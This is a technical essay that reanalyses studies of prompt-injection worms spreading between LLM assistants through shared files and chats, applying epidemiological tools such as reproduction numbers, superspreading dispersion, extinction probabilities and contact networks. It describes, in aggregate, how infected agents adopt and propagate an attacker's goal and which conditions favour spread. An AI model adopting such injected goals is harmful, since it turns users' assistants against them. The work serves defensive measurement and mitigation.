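For each file that a clean assistant read, the researchers checked whether the file carried the attacker's goal and, if so, whether the assistant adopted it. The probability that the file carried the goal ranged from 0.18 to 0.55, depending on the model. When it did, the probability that the assistant adopted the goal was 1.00 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, 0.94 for GPT-OSS-120B, 0.76 for Kimi-K2.6 and 0.69 for GPT-5.6 Luna.

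The study concludes that exposure limits the spread, and the arithmetic supports this. Even perfect conversion would have raised Luna's infections per read by only 45%, whereas infecting every file would have raised infections per read by at least 80% for every model.

But the exposure rate rises during a run, so it isn't a fixed property of the model or the prompt. At the start, only one file is infected, so nearly every read is harmless. Later, many authors are infected, and so are many of their files. An average over the whole run therefore partly measures how far the outbreak has spread, and using it as a factor in T would count the number of carriers twice.

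Calculating T requires the chance that a file written by an infected assistant is itself infected. Infected assistants running GPT-OSS-120B or DeepSeek-V4-Pro included the goal in 83–86% of the files they wrote, and those running Luna or Kimi-K2.6 did so about half as often. Multiplying these rates by the conversion rates gives a T of roughly 0.8 per read for the first pair and 0.3 for the second. These values are not in the study and are somewhat too high for full infection, but they show that the model affects exposure as well as conversion. Luna lowers T more by leaving the goal out of the files it writes than by resisting the goal when it reads.

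About 100% of the 1,473 infected agents still had both the goal and the instructions in memory at every check up to 15 steps after infection. Because there was no measurable recovery, only the end of the run limited the infectious period.

In a set of larger runs with 30 assistants each, 42 of the 360 assistants never became infected. Of these, 25 never read a file that the judge had marked as infected. The other 17 read at least one, and 15 of them ran on Luna. One Luna assistant read six infected versions without adopting the goal. If every read had an independent 0.69 chance of converting the reader, this would happen about once in 1,100 cases, and Luna's runs included only 90 assistants. Some assistants were probably more resistant than average, as the retries in the AgentWorm trials also suggested. For Luna, then, both resistance and limited exposure helped limit the final size of the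 outbreak.

### Chains that the end of a run cuts off

Hop survival is the share of runs in which the prompt reached at least a given number of hops. Without any correction, 24% of Luna's runs reached the fourth hop, compared with 44% for Kimi-K2.6, 61% for GPT-OSS-120B and 76% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

These shares combine chains that stopped because no further assistant picked up the prompt with chains that were still going when the simulation ended. Counting both as failures makes the prompt look less durable than it was. Medical researchers face the same problem with patients who are still alive when a trial ends. They treat these patients as censored, meaning that their survival is known only up to that point.

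The researchers treated a chain as censored if every assistant was infected at the end, or if the run ended within three steps of the chain reaching its deepest hop. This applied to 65 of 69 DeepSeek-V4-Pro runs. They then used the Kaplan-Meier method, which estimates the probability that a chain survives each hop and multiplies those probabilities. An invented example with 20 runs shows how it works.

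| Hop | Runs that reached it | Stopped there | Censored there | Uncorrected survival | Kaplan-Meier survival | Survival without censored runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 4 | 4 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 12 | 3 | 3 | 60% | 80% | 75% |
| 3 | 6 | 0 | 6 | 30% | 60% | 50% |

Four of the 20 runs stopped at the first hop, so Kaplan-Meier survival to the second hop is 1 − 4/20 = 80%. Three of the 12 runs that reached the second hop then stopped, so survival to the third is 80% × (1 − 3/12) = 60%.

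The study's formula tends to overestimate survival. It keeps the four runs censored at the first hop among the 20, as though they had reached the second hop, but whether they would have is unknown. The last column excludes them from the first-hop calculation, which gives 12/16 = 75%, and then 75% × 6/9 = 50%. When most runs are censored, as for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, this choice could change the estimate considerably.

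With the Kaplan-Meier correction, 85% of DeepSeek-V4-Pro chains and 73% of GPT-OSS-120B chains survived to the seventh hop. The researchers also estimated a single continuation probability per model:

**continuation probability = successful further hops / (successful further hops + chains that stopped)**

In the invented example, this is (12 + 6)/(18 + 7) = 0.72. The study's values were 0.71 for Luna, 0.84 for Kimi-K2.6, 0.93 for GPT-OSS-120B and 0.98 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

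The version without the external service had an average continuation probability of 0.73, about the same as Luna's with the service. But the corrected survival figures imply that 92% of chains got from the first hop to the second, and only 51% of those continued to the third. So extending 0.73 to longer chains would probably overstate how far the prompt can spread without the service.

The three-step limit may also have classified some slow chains as stopped. The researchers chose it because 90% of the observed delays between hops were three steps or shorter. But a run of 10 to 20 steps is too short to capture many long delays, and Park, Champredon and Dushoff (2020), in *Inferring generation-interval distributions from contact-tracing data*, explain that cutting off observation makes recorded intervals too short. Hops could be slow because, in most settings, the average assistant acted only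 once every three to six steps, and each hop requires one assistant to write a file and another to read it. Changing the limit to two or four steps moved the estimates by at most 0.04. A much longer limit would treat more chains as censored and raise the continuation probabilities, mainly for Luna and Kimi-K2.6, whose chains more often ended with time remaining.

### Why these probabilities are not reproduction numbers

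All four continuation probabilities are below 1. If they were reproduction numbers, every outbreak would shrink from the start, yet in the larger runs the prompt reached 60–100% of assistants.

R0 and the continuation probability can differ widely. If every carrier infects one agent, both are 1. If every carrier infects three, R0 is 3 but the continuation probability is 1. A carrier that infects ten agents half the time and none otherwise infects five on average, but a chain that depends on it continues with probability 0.5.

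The number of carriers at each hop also affects the result, because the chain continues if any one of them infects somebody. If two carriers each have an independent 50% chance of infecting somebody, the chain continues 75% of the time.

*Mind Viruses* gives a rule of thumb that a prompt tends to spread exponentially if agents interact with more than 1/p others, where p is the chance of infection per meeting. Luna's 0.71 can't be used as p because it already covers all the contacts of all the carriers at a hop. Using it would wrongly suggest that 1.4 contacts are enough for exponential spread.

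### Transmission trees with 30 assistants

To count infections per carrier, the researchers ran each model once in each of three larger settings, for 12 runs in total. Each setting had 30 assistants, about 190 tasks spread over 60 time steps, and three contaminated files that started with different assistants. People belonged to overlapping social circles, which determined who could share files with whom.

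An assistant counted as infected from the first step at which it saved the attacker's goal or wrote an infected file. Its source depended on the last file it had read before then that was either written by an already infected assistant or one of the three original contaminated files. The source was the assistant that wrote that file, or no assistant if the file was one of the original three.

The researchers defined early infections as those up to step 15. The table compares the resulting reproduction numbers with the continuation probabilities from the smaller settings.

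| Model | Continuation probability | Early reproduction number | Reproduction number, steps 16–30 | Kappa | Share of the 30 assistants infected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.71 | 1.32 | 0.94 | Over 1,000 | 60–80% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 0.84 | 2.12 | 0.41 | 0.37 | 77–97% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.93 | 1.57 | 0.57 | 1.18 | 90–100% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.98 | 1.59 | 0.68 | 0.62 | 90–100% |

The models rank differently on the two measures. Kimi-K2.6 had the highest early reproduction number but only the third-highest continuation probability. The early reproduction number pooled over all four models was 1.66, but it is based on 103 early infections, too few for a precise estimate.

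The runs lasted 51 to 55 steps, so the researchers could follow each early carrier for at least 36 more steps. They probably missed few of these carriers' infections, since the median generation interval was 10 steps and the middle half fell between 7 and 16. Averaging over all 318 infected assistants instead would have given an estimate of at most 0.90, because 32 of them started with a contaminated file, leaving at most 286 that another assistant could have infected.

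The figure of 1.66 probably underestimates R0 for these settings. By step 20, between 28% and 43% of assistants were infected, depending on the model, so many of the early carriers' files reached readers that already had the prompt. If an average of two-thirds of readers were uninfected while the early carriers were spreading the prompt, R0 in a well-mixed population would be about 1.66 / (2/3) = 2.5. Longer runs could also have given higher values, since carriers did not recover.

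Neither figure transfers easily to a real office. The researchers designed the schedules so that outbreaks would neither die out nor trivially reach everyone. Between two and six independent files could reach every assistant, and 65–80% of assistants were within three hops of a starting point. Any prompt that models readily copied was therefore likely to have a reproduction number above 1.

### A few assistants cause most infections

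Across the 12 runs, 53% of infected assistants infected nobody, and the 20% that infected the most others caused 69% of transmissions. Some of this unevenness would be expected even if all infected assistants were equally infectious. They infected at most 0.9 others on average, so chance alone would leave at least 41% of them infecting nobody. In Luna's runs, no assistant infected more than three others, but the top 20% still caused 49% of transmissions. That 49% is a better baseline for the 69% than 20% is.

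Late infection explains another part, because an assistant infected near the end has little time to infect others. But among those infected by step 30, 43% infected nobody and the top 20% caused 62% of transmissions.

The researchers measured the remaining unevenness by fitting a negative binomial distribution, in which the variance exceeds the mean by the mean squared divided by kappa. At a mean of 0.9 infections, Kimi-K2.6's kappa of 0.37 gives a variance of about 3.1. A very large kappa, such as Luna's, gives about 0.9, as equal infectiousness would. Pooled over the models, kappa was 0.79, compared with estimates mostly between 0.1 and 0.6 for SARS and COVID-19.

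A low kappa makes the number of infections from a single carrier much less predictable. With an average of 2.12 infections and a kappa of 0.37, a carrier infects nobody about 49% of the time. If all carriers were equally infectious and the average were the same, this would happen only 12% of the time.

The assistants that infected the most others seem to have done so mainly because of their place in the workflow. The top three infected 19, 16 and 12 others, and each had its files read by more assistants than any other in its run. The one that infected 19 also accounts for much of Kimi-K2.6's high average. Without it, the model's early reproduction number would be 1.42.

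A single file often led to most of a run's infections. In one DeepSeek-V4-Pro run, a file written at step 5 directly infected 14 assistants over the next 41 steps. Including the later infections that stemmed from those 14, the file accounted for 22 of the run's 30 infections. Removing it early could have prevented far more infections than cleaning a typical assistant.

In another run of the same model, the first assistant to receive a contaminated file resisted it, but three others later read the same file and converted. Those three and the assistants infected through them made up 25 of the run's 28 infections. Counting infections per assistant misses the original file's role in this run, because no assistant was the source of those three conversions.

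### Whether the numbers fit the growth curve

The number of infected assistants rose roughly linearly, by about one every two steps, or one every two to three steps for Luna, even though an early reproduction number of 1.66 seems to imply exponential growth.

These results are compatible because the runs were short relative to the generation interval. If the number of infected assistants multiplies by 1.66 every 10 steps, it grows by about 5% per step. An average run had 8.6 infected assistants at step 15, so exponential growth would give about 14 at step 25 and 24 at step 35. Linear growth of one assistant every two steps would give about 14 and 19. The two predictions differ clearly only after step 25, when many assistants are already infected and growth would have slowed anyway. A population of 30 is too small to show several generations of unhindered growth.

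*Share-Borne AI Virus* attributes the linear growth to the falling number of clean assistants and the limited exchange of files. But a falling number of clean assistants would normally produce an S-shaped curve, with growth speeding up before it slows. The schedule of turns may better explain the straight line. Most assistants that became infected did so on or shortly after their first turn, and the correlation between first turn and infection time was 0.96. Once infected files were common, the number of new infections per step depended largely on how many assistants were taking their first turn, and adding more carriers would have made little difference.

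If so, neither the growth rate nor the 10-step interval would carry over to users who work at a different pace. The researchers attribute the interval mainly to the schedule because its median was about the same for every model. Readers picked up the prompt a median of three steps after an author had written the file, so the carrier probably spent much of the 10 steps waiting for its next writing task.

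The observed intervals may also be shorter than they would be in a large, uninfected population. Park and colleagues explain that late contacts are more likely to reach somebody who is already infected, so fewer long intervals are observed. *Detecting changes in generation and serial intervals under varying pathogen biology* simulated household outbreaks and found shorter intervals when several infected people competed to infect the same contacts. Most assistants in the 30-agent runs could receive the prompt from several sources, so those intervals likely have the same bias.

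### How the source rule affects the result

When an assistant has read files from several carriers, the log shows the possible sources but not which one infected it. Bakshy, Hofman and colleagues (2011), in *Everyone's an Influencer*, had the same problem when tracking links that Twitter users reposted. They tried giving credit for a repost to the first person the user had seen post the link, to the most recent, or equally to all of them. The choice of rule changed the numbers slightly but didn't affect the main findings.

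That result gives only weak reassurance about small groups of agents. The average link in the Twitter data reached 1.14 users, including the person who first posted it, so there were few infections to reassign. In a group of 30 where nearly every agent becomes infected, an agent is much more likely to have been exposed several times. Twitter users could also post the same link independently, which made some apparent transmissions false. This is much less of a problem in the agent tests, because the attacker's goal entered each run only through the contaminated files.

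*Share-Borne AI Virus* attributes each infection to the most recent possible source. The rule accepts any file from an infected author, even if the file is clean. Luna and Kimi-K2.6 left the goal out of more than half of their files, so an infection caused by one file could be attributed to a later, harmless one. This seems to have been rare, since 23 of the 24 assigned sources that the researchers could check involved an infected file.

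The rule could have misassigned at most 30 of the 286 infections in assistants that did not start with a contaminated file, plus any infections involving files that the judge did not examine. In the other 256 cases, the assistant had read no file judged to be infected before the one that infected it, so its first and most recent exposures were the same.

The 103 early carriers caused about 171 infections. Reassigning all 30 doubtful infections from later carriers to early ones would raise the pooled early reproduction number from 1.66 to 1.95. Reassigning all 30 the other way would lower it to 1.37, so it stays above 1 in both extreme cases.

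Crediting the first exposure would tend to raise the early reproduction number and lengthen the generation interval, since first exposures usually come from carriers that have been infected for longer. Splitting the credit equally would make transmission look more even and raise kappa. The choice of rule would not change the total number of infections with a known source.

Some infections also have no known source. In one run, the transmission trees that started from the three contaminated files included only 58% of infected assistants. If early carriers caused some of the remaining infections, their reproduction number was higher than reported.

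Another option is to divide the credit by probability. *Practical considerations for measuring the effective reproductive number, Rt* describes a method by Wallinga and Teunis that weights each possible source by how common the resulting generation interval is. Suppose an assistant infected at step 12 had read files from carriers infected at steps 2 and 9. If 10% of generation intervals last ten steps and 5% last three, the earlier carrier gets two-thirds of the credit and the later one gets a third. Each carrier's reproduction number is the sum of its shares.

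*Measles transmission during a large outbreak in California* combines this method with known links, which it assigns a probability of 1. File logs would allow a similar refinement, because a researcher could rule out every carrier whose files the assistant had never read. But the method requires a distribution of generation intervals, and the only one available for AI agents comes from trees that depend on a source rule. Running the same agents with one carrier at a time would avoid this circularity, because every infection could be traced to that carrier.

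## Judging estimates from small populations and few runs

The early reproduction number of 1.66 for assistants that share files comes from 103 carriers in 12 runs of 30 assistants. Many published tests are no larger, and small numbers can distort an estimate in three ways. Clean agents run out before the researcher has seen many infections. Chance determines whether a lone carrier starts an outbreak. And one agent that infects many others can raise the average.

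### How soon clean agents run out

Suppose a researcher estimates R0 using only the carriers from the period when at most 10% of agents are infected. The table shows how many such carriers each run would supply and how many runs it would take to observe 100.

| Agents per run | Usable carriers per run | Runs needed for 100 carriers |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 100 |
| 30 | 3 | 34 |
| 50 | 5 | 20 |
| 256 | 25 | 4 |
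| 1,000 | 100 | 1 |

The 30-assistant runs each started with three contaminated files, so the first readers of those files could reach the 10% limit on their own. The limit also only reduces the problem, because the carriers counted within it remain infectious as more of the population becomes infected.

A small population also limits how high an estimate can go. In a group of 10, no carrier can infect more than nine others, so a test of this size can't distinguish an R0 of 15 from an R0 of 50.

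### The societies in Prompt Infection

In *Prompt Infection*, Lee and Tiwari (2024) simulated societies of 10 to 50 GPT-4o agents. They started each society with one infected agent and recorded how many turns it took to infect the rest. Each memory an agent stored had a score that influenced whether it returned to the model's context. A prompt that manipulated its own score spread through the whole society, but without this manipulation the infection died out. The paper reports 100 runs for a separate test of how models rate memories, but doesn't state how many times the researchers repeated each outbreak.

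In principle, a researcher can estimate a growth factor from such results by comparing societies of different sizes. Suppose that agents talk in random pairs and a carrier infects a clean partner half the time. The number of carriers then grows by a factor of about 1.5 per turn at first, so a society of 50 needs about four more turns of early growth than a society of 10 (ln 5 / ln 1.5).

With one run of each size, chance could easily hide this difference. The first carrier takes two turns on average to infect anybody, with a standard deviation of 1.4 turns. Variation in this first step alone adds a standard deviation of 2 turns to the difference between two runs. A gap of anywhere from zero to eight turns would be unsurprising, and a gap of eight turns would give an estimated growth factor of only about 1.2. Averaging 25 runs of each size would reduce the standard deviation from the first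 step to 0.4 turns.

The time to full infection also includes the wait for the last few clean agents to meet a carrier, which reveals little about early growth. As in the pair chats, a growth factor would not give R0 without knowing how long agents stay infectious, and the time to full infection doesn't show that. It also doesn't show how many others each carrier infected, so it can't be used to estimate kappa.

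The contrast between the two versions of the prompt is more informative, because it suggests that the prompt has to be retrieved from memory repeatedly to spread. But an infection can die out by chance even when R0 is above 1, so the result without score manipulation doesn't establish that R0 was below 1.

### The chance that one introduction dies out

A branching process gives the size of this risk. It treats each carrier as the start of its own small outbreak, independent of the others, with an unlimited supply of clean agents. Let q be the chance that an outbreak from one carrier eventually stops. If the carrier infects three agents, all three of their outbreaks have to stop, which has a chance of q³. Averaging over all the numbers of agents that the carrier might infect gives an equation for q. If those numbers follow a negative binomial distribution with mean R and dispersion kappa,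 the equation is

**q = (1 + R × (1 − q) / kappa)^(−kappa)**

Lloyd-Smith and colleagues (2005) used this method for human diseases in *Superspreading and the effect of individual variation on disease emergence*. If all carriers are equally infectious, the number of others each one infects follows a Poisson distribution, and the equation becomes q = e^(−R × (1 − q)).

Repeated substitution solves either equation, starting with q = 0 on the right-hand side and putting each result back in there. With the pooled values from *Share-Borne AI Virus*, R = 1.66 and kappa = 0.79, the first step gives 41%, the chance that the first carrier infects nobody. The next steps give 53% and 58%, the chances that the outbreak has stopped by the second and third generation. The values level off at 64%. With the same R but equally infectious carriers, they level off at only 33%.

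The chance that three independent introductions would all fail is 0.64³, or about 26%. If carriers were equally infectious, it would be between 3% and 4%. These figures and the others derived from the branching process below are calculations that do not appear in the study.

One failed outbreak is weak evidence that R0 is below 1. By the same equations, a single introduction with an R0 of 2 dies out 20% of the time if carriers are equally infectious, and 64% of the time if kappa is 0.5. Ten independent introductions with that R0 would all die out only about 1% of the time, even with a kappa of 0.5.

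### Comparing the calculation with single introductions

The 64% combines two numbers from different groups of infected assistants. The 1.66 is an average over assistants infected by step 15, but *Share-Borne AI Virus* describes kappa as fitted to the number of infections each infected assistant caused, apparently including assistants infected late. Those assistants had little time to infect others, so including them makes transmission look more uneven than it was for assistants infected early and raises the calculated chance of extinction.

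The study's smaller settings, each with 3 to 12 assistants and one contaminated file, provide a rough check. The file infected at least one assistant in 80% of runs with GPT-5.6 Luna, 78% with Kimi-K2.6, and nearly all runs with the other two models. The last column below shows how often the prompt then failed to reach a second hop.

| Model | Early reproduction number | Kappa | Calculated chance that an introduction dies out | Calculated chance that a carrier infects nobody | Measured share of chains that ended at the first hop |
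|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 1.32 | Over 1,000 | 56% | 27% | 29% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 2.12 | 0.37 | 68% | 49% | 14% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 1.57 | 1.18 | 61% | 37% | 7% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1.59 | 0.62 | 71% | 45% | 7% |

The calculation fits Luna, whose carriers showed no extra unevenness, but it greatly overestimates early failure for the other three models. The comparison is inexact because the small settings had different schedules and the original file could infect several assistants at the first hop, which would make the chain less likely to stop there. Still, the gap is large enough to suggest that 64% is too high for these assistants. A better calculation would use a kappa estimated only from early carriers.

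A higher reproduction number doesn't necessarily make an outbreak more likely. In the table, Kimi-K2.6 has the highest early reproduction number and Luna the lowest, but a single introduction is more likely to die out with Kimi-K2.6 than with Luna.

### Why failed introductions belong in the estimate

A researcher who discards runs in which nothing happened will overestimate R0, because in outbreaks that survive, the first carrier tends to have infected unusually many agents. With R = 1.66 and kappa = 0.79, the first carrier infects an average of 3.5 agents in surviving outbreaks, more than twice the true average. If all carriers were equally infectious, the first would infect an average of 2.2 agents in surviving outbreaks.

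Starting each run with several carriers makes failed runs rare, but it also hides how often a single introduction fails. All 12 runs with 30 assistants produced an outbreak, although four of the 36 assistants that started with a contaminated file never became infected. This result puts an upper limit of about 22% on the chance that a run fails, at 95% confidence. If a run fails only when three independent introductions all fail, each introduction could still have up to about a 60% chance of failing. Twelve successful runs with one introduction each would have lowered that limit to about 22%.

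The three introductions in a run were not fully independent, because they could spread only among the same 30 assistants. In 10 of the 12 runs, more than half of the infections descended from one file. The other files may have contributed little because they failed by chance or because the leading outbreak had already reached their potential readers. A single run can't distinguish between these explanations.

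A test that ends too early can also record an outbreak as extinct when it has only paused. In one GPT-OSS-120B run, the outbreak from one file infected no assistants for 23 steps, then infected five more because its contaminated files were still in circulation.

### How one agent affects the average

Kimi-K2.6's early reproduction number of 2.12 comes from only 25 carriers. Removing the assistant that infected 19 others would lower that number to about 1.4 and the pooled estimate for all four models from 1.66 to 1.49.

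Leaving out the most successful carrier is a useful check, but 1.4 is not a corrected estimate, because that assistant did infect 19 others and uneven transmission occasionally produces such carriers. With a mean of 2.12 and a kappa of 0.37, slightly under 1% of carriers would infect 19 or more, and a sample of 25 would include at least one such carrier about a fifth of the time. Most samples would therefore miss these carriers and underestimate the true mean, while the occasional sample that includes one would greatly overestimate it.

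With this mean and kappa, the variance is about 14, so the standard error for 25 carriers is √(14/25), or about 0.75. The approximate 95% interval, 0.6 to 3.6, includes 1, so the sample is too small to show that this model's early reproduction number is above 1, let alone higher than another model's.

The same calculation gives a reasonably narrow interval for the pooled estimate, about 1.2 to 2.1, but it assumes that the 103 carriers are independent observations.

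### When repeated runs are not independent

The 12 runs used only three settings, and in each setting all four models had the same schedule of tasks and the same three starting assistants. If a schedule happened to give an early carrier many readers, it could raise the estimate for all four models, and running a fifth model on that schedule would not average out the effect.

Results from the smaller settings suggest that differences between settings are large. For Luna and Kimi-K2.6, the share of assistants infected ranged from 0% to 100%, even among settings with the same level of workload. The researchers conclude that spread depends more on the specific workflow than on its general type.

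Suppose, as an invented example, that the infection counts of carriers in the same setting have a correlation of 0.1. The 103 carriers in three settings would then provide about as much information as 24 independent ones, and the interval around 1.66 would widen to about 0.7 to 2.6. Competition for the same clean readers would have the opposite effect, since one carrier's success leaves fewer infections for the rest. Three settings are too few to measure the balance between these effects reliably.

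The pair chats in *Agent Smith* have a related problem, because the low-diversity runs seem to have shared one sequence of pairings. Gu and colleagues ran five target texts for each of four versions of the image, 20 runs in total. All four versions had the same average cumulative count, with exactly 59 of 256 agents at round 8, 240 at round 16 and 255 at round 24.

Independent runs should differ far more than this. If a run starts with one carrier that has a perfect image, the number of carriers after eight rounds would average roughly 26, with a standard deviation of about 14, because each carrier has only a one-in-two chance of asking the questions in any round. The researchers also had the model always output its most likely next word, which removes randomness from the text and leaves the pairings as the main source of chance.

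Gu and colleagues' public instructions for running the code do not explain how the software draws the pairs or whether it resets the random numbers for each run, so we cannot confirm that the runs share a sequence.

If all 20 runs used the same pairings, the variation among them would understate how much a new outbreak could differ, because the image would have been tested 20 times on a single random set of pairings. Using the same pairings would still be a sensible way to compare versions of an image, since no version could benefit from luckier pairings.

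### Starting with many carriers

The largest *Agent Smith* run skipped the early stage, when luck matters most. According to the main text, the researchers placed the image in the albums of 1,024 agents to save computing time, although a figure caption describes a single randomly selected agent. The reported speed fits the main text. If the number of carriers grew on average by a factor of at most 1.5 per round, one carrier would lead to at most about 57,000 after 27 rounds and 290,000 after 31, but the run nearly saturated a population of about a million in that time.

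Growing from one carrier to 1,024 at the maximum average rate would take about 17 rounds. The run therefore started roughly 17 rounds into the outbreak that the caption describes, so its total of about 30 rounds can't be used to estimate how long an outbreak starting from one carrier would take.

For this image, skipping the early stage mainly hides variation in timing. A carrier with a ten-image album is very unlikely to lose the image before passing it on, so few introductions would fail completely. But one in four would infect nobody in the first two rounds, which would delay the rest of the outbreak. With 1,024 starting carriers, early and late starts average out, and the growth curve looks smooth.

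The same design would also hide the failures of a prompt that agents often lose or ignore. Even if each introduction had a 64% chance of dying out, about 370 of the 1,024 would survive, and the outbreak would look reliable. Making that many introductions would be realistic for an attacker who can reach a thousand agents at once, but not for one who plants a single file.

### What to report

A reader needs the number of independent outbreaks as well as the number of runs or infected agents. Two runs are independent only if the researcher drew the pairings, schedules and starting agents separately for each. Repeating one schedule with several models or target texts is still useful, but the researcher should report that the schedule was the same.

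Researchers should report failed introductions alongside successful ones and define failure before the test. Runs that start with one carrier are the most useful for measuring how often introductions fail. Estimating a failure rate near 64% to within 10 percentage points takes about 90 such runs, which is more practical with 30 agents than with a million. Small populations are therefore good for measuring how often outbreaks start, though poor for measuring how they grow.

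To calculate an interval for the reproduction number, the researcher should resample whole runs rather than individual carriers, which keeps together carriers that shared a schedule and competed for the same agents. For each resample, the researcher draws runs at random, with repeats allowed, and recalculates the estimate from all the carriers in them. If several runs used the same schedule, the researcher should resample schedules instead of runs. *Share-Borne AI Virus* resampled its 36 smaller settings and got an interval of 0.63 to 0.77 for Luna's continuation probability. With three settings, only ten different resamples are possible, so listing the three estimates would be more informative than an interval.

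Papers should report the population size, the number of starting carriers, and the share of agents already infected while the early carriers were spreading the prompt alongside the estimate. Readers can then adjust the estimate for contacts with agents that already held the prompt.

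## Adjusting for uneven contacts and mixed models in real deployments

More runs reduce the effect of chance on an estimate, but they can't correct for a contact pattern that differs from the deployment's. In *Agent Smith*, every agent chatted with one other agent per round, and the AgentWorm projection gave every carrier five peers. In an office or on a public platform, a few agents may exchange text with far more others than the rest, and the agents may run different models. Either difference can push R0 above or below 1 even if the average number of contacts stays the same.

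Pereira adjusts R0 by multiplying the well-mixed value by a structural factor, which can amplify or suppress the spread. The networks and mixed populations below are invented examples, and their R0 values are calculations, not study results.

### Why the average number of contacts is not enough

Suppose that each agent has a fixed set of contacts and that chance alone determines who is connected to whom. Here T has to cover the whole infectious period, so it is the probability that a carrier infects a given contact at any time before it recovers. For example, if a carrier messages the contact once per step with a 1% chance of transmission, and then has a 20% chance of recovering, T is 0.01 / (1 − 0.99 × 0.80), or about 5%. In such a network,

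**R0 = T × (mean of squared contacts − mean contacts) / mean contacts**

The squares appear because an agent's number of contacts affects both how likely it is to receive the prompt and how many agents it can pass the prompt to. An agent with 60 contacts is 30 times as likely to receive the prompt as an agent with two, and once infected, it has 59 other agents to pass it to instead of one. The fraction in the formula is the average number of contacts a newly infected agent has, not counting the agent that infected it.

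In an example network of 1,000 agents, 950 have two contacts each and 50 hubs have 60 each, for an average of 4.9. The table compares this network with one that has the same average but where every agent has four or five contacts.

| Network | Mean contacts | Mean of squared contacts | Contacts left after infection | R0 at T = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even | 4.9 | 24 | 3.9 | 0.2 |
| Uneven | 4.9 | 184 | 36.5 | 1.8 |

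The hubs are only 5% of the agents but have 3,000 of the 4,900 contacts summed across all agents, so about 61% of the agents that catch the prompt early are hubs. A researcher who knew only the average number of contacts would conclude that the prompt dies out quickly.

R0 here describes a typical carrier once the prompt has started to spread, not an agent chosen at random. A random first carrier infects an average of 4.9 × 0.05, or about 0.25, agents in either network. If transmissions to different contacts are independent and the network is large, a prompt has about a 5% chance of causing a lasting outbreak if it starts with an ordinary agent and a 76% chance if it starts with a hub. A test that seeds agents at random and counts only the first carrier's infections would therefore miss almost all of the risk.

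A prompt can also have a high R0 in an uneven network without reaching most agents. If recovered agents are immune, an outbreak with an R0 of 1.8 eventually reaches about 74% of agents in a well-mixed population. In the uneven network, where the hubs sustain the outbreak among themselves, it reaches about 8% of agents, made up of three-quarters of the hubs and one in 20 of the ordinary agents.

### Capping the hubs' contacts

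Because the formula squares contact counts, limiting the largest ones lowers R0 quickly. In the next table, T stays at 0.05 and ordinary agents replace any hub contacts they lose, so each still has two contacts.

| Most contacts a hub may have | Mean contacts | R0 |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 4.9 | 1.83 |
| 40 | 3.9 | 1.02 |
| 30 | 3.4 | 0.67 |
| 20 | 2.9 | 0.36 |

A cap of 30 removes 31% of all contacts and lowers R0 by 63%. Removing the same number of contacts at random would lower R0 by only 31%, to about 1.27. Lowering T can also bring R0 below 1, but T would have to fall from 5% to below 2.7%, for hubs as well as ordinary agents.

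The cap on contacts has to account for how many messages the hubs send. If a hub loses half its contacts but sends the remaining ones twice as many messages, T for each remaining contact rises and cancels some of the benefit. A limit on messages can work as well as a limit on contacts. If every carrier could write only five messages while infectious, each with a 5% chance of transmission, it would infect at most 0.25 agents on average, however many contacts it had.

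### When the formula fails

The example network is too small for the formula to hold exactly. With random connections, each hub should have about 37 links to the other 49 hubs, which would require some pairs to be linked twice. If each pair can have only one link, a hub has just over 31 links to other hubs and R0 is about 1.6. The value of 1.8 applies to a much larger network with the same mix of agents.

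Clustering, in which an agent's contacts also have contact with one another, usually makes the formula's estimate too high. In an isolated team of six agents that all talk to one another, each has five contacts. At T = 0.4 the formula gives an R0 of 1.6, but the prompt can never infect more than six agents.

Spread also depends on whether hubs have contact with one another. Suppose hubs with 60 contacts exchange messages only with ordinary agents, and each ordinary agent has contact with two hubs. An infected hub passes the prompt to 59 × 0.05, or about 3 ordinary agents, but each of these has only one other hub to infect. Two hops therefore multiply the number of infected hubs by 59 × 0.05 × 1 × 0.05, or about 0.15, and the outbreak dies out. An assistant that coordinates 60 specialised agents in this pattern is much less dangerous than one that also exchanges messages with dozens of other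 coordinators.

Repeated contacts with the same agent should be counted in T. Counting ten emails to one colleague as ten contacts would make the formula square the number of emails instead of the number of agents the carrier can reach. If agents keep meeting new partners, the formula no longer needs to subtract the agent that infected them. This doubles the number of agents that a carrier with two contacts can go on to infect, but makes little difference for a hub.

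Many contacts also work in only one direction. A post goes from its author to its readers, and a reader who never replies can't infect the author. For links of this kind, the number of agents that an agent reads and the number that read it have to be separate:

**R0 = T × mean of (agents it reads × agents that read it) / mean contacts**

Suppose the 50 hubs each have 60 readers, but every agent, including the hubs, reads about five others. R0 is then 4.9 × 0.05, or about 0.25, because hubs are no more likely than other agents to catch the prompt. A widely read agent raises R0 only if it also reads a lot. A hub is still a dangerous place for an attacker to start, since an infected hub passes the prompt to three readers on average.

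The order of contacts can rule out paths that a network map shows. For this reason, *Share-Borne AI Virus* represents its workflows as a sequence of reads and writes. If Alice's assistant writes a handoff document for Bob before it reads a contaminated report, the document can't carry the prompt. When each contact happens once and in random order, half of two-contact paths and a sixth of three-contact paths are in the right order. A network map that combines a year of messages can therefore greatly overstate how far a prompt could travel in a week.

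### A table of who infects whom

T also varies when a deployment mixes models, because it depends on whether the carrier's model reproduces the prompt and whether the recipient's model adopts it. A deployment with two models therefore requires four values of T, one for each pairing of carrier and recipient.

Suppose half of the agents run model A, which is compliant, and half run model B, which is more resistant. Each carrier contacts eight clean agents while infectious, four on each model. Each cell shows the number of contacts multiplied by T.

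| | New carriers on A | New carriers on B |
|---|---|---|
| From one carrier on A | 4 × 0.30 = 1.2 | 4 × 0.05 = 0.2 |
| From one carrier on B | 4 × 0.075 = 0.3 | 4 × 0.025 = 0.1 |

A carrier on model A infects 1.4 agents in total and a carrier on model B infects 0.4, so the prompt spreads even though the simple average is 0.9. If 50 agents on each model start with it, they infect 90 agents, 75 on A and 15 on B. Those 90 infect 111, who infect about 139. The number of carriers in each generation falls from 100 to 90 and then grows, because most of the later carriers run the more infectious model.

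After a few generations the number of carriers multiplies by the same factor each time. This factor is R0, and mathematicians call it the table's largest eigenvalue. For a table with a and b in the top row and c and d in the bottom row,

**R0 = (a + d + √((a − d)² + 4 × b × c)) / 2**

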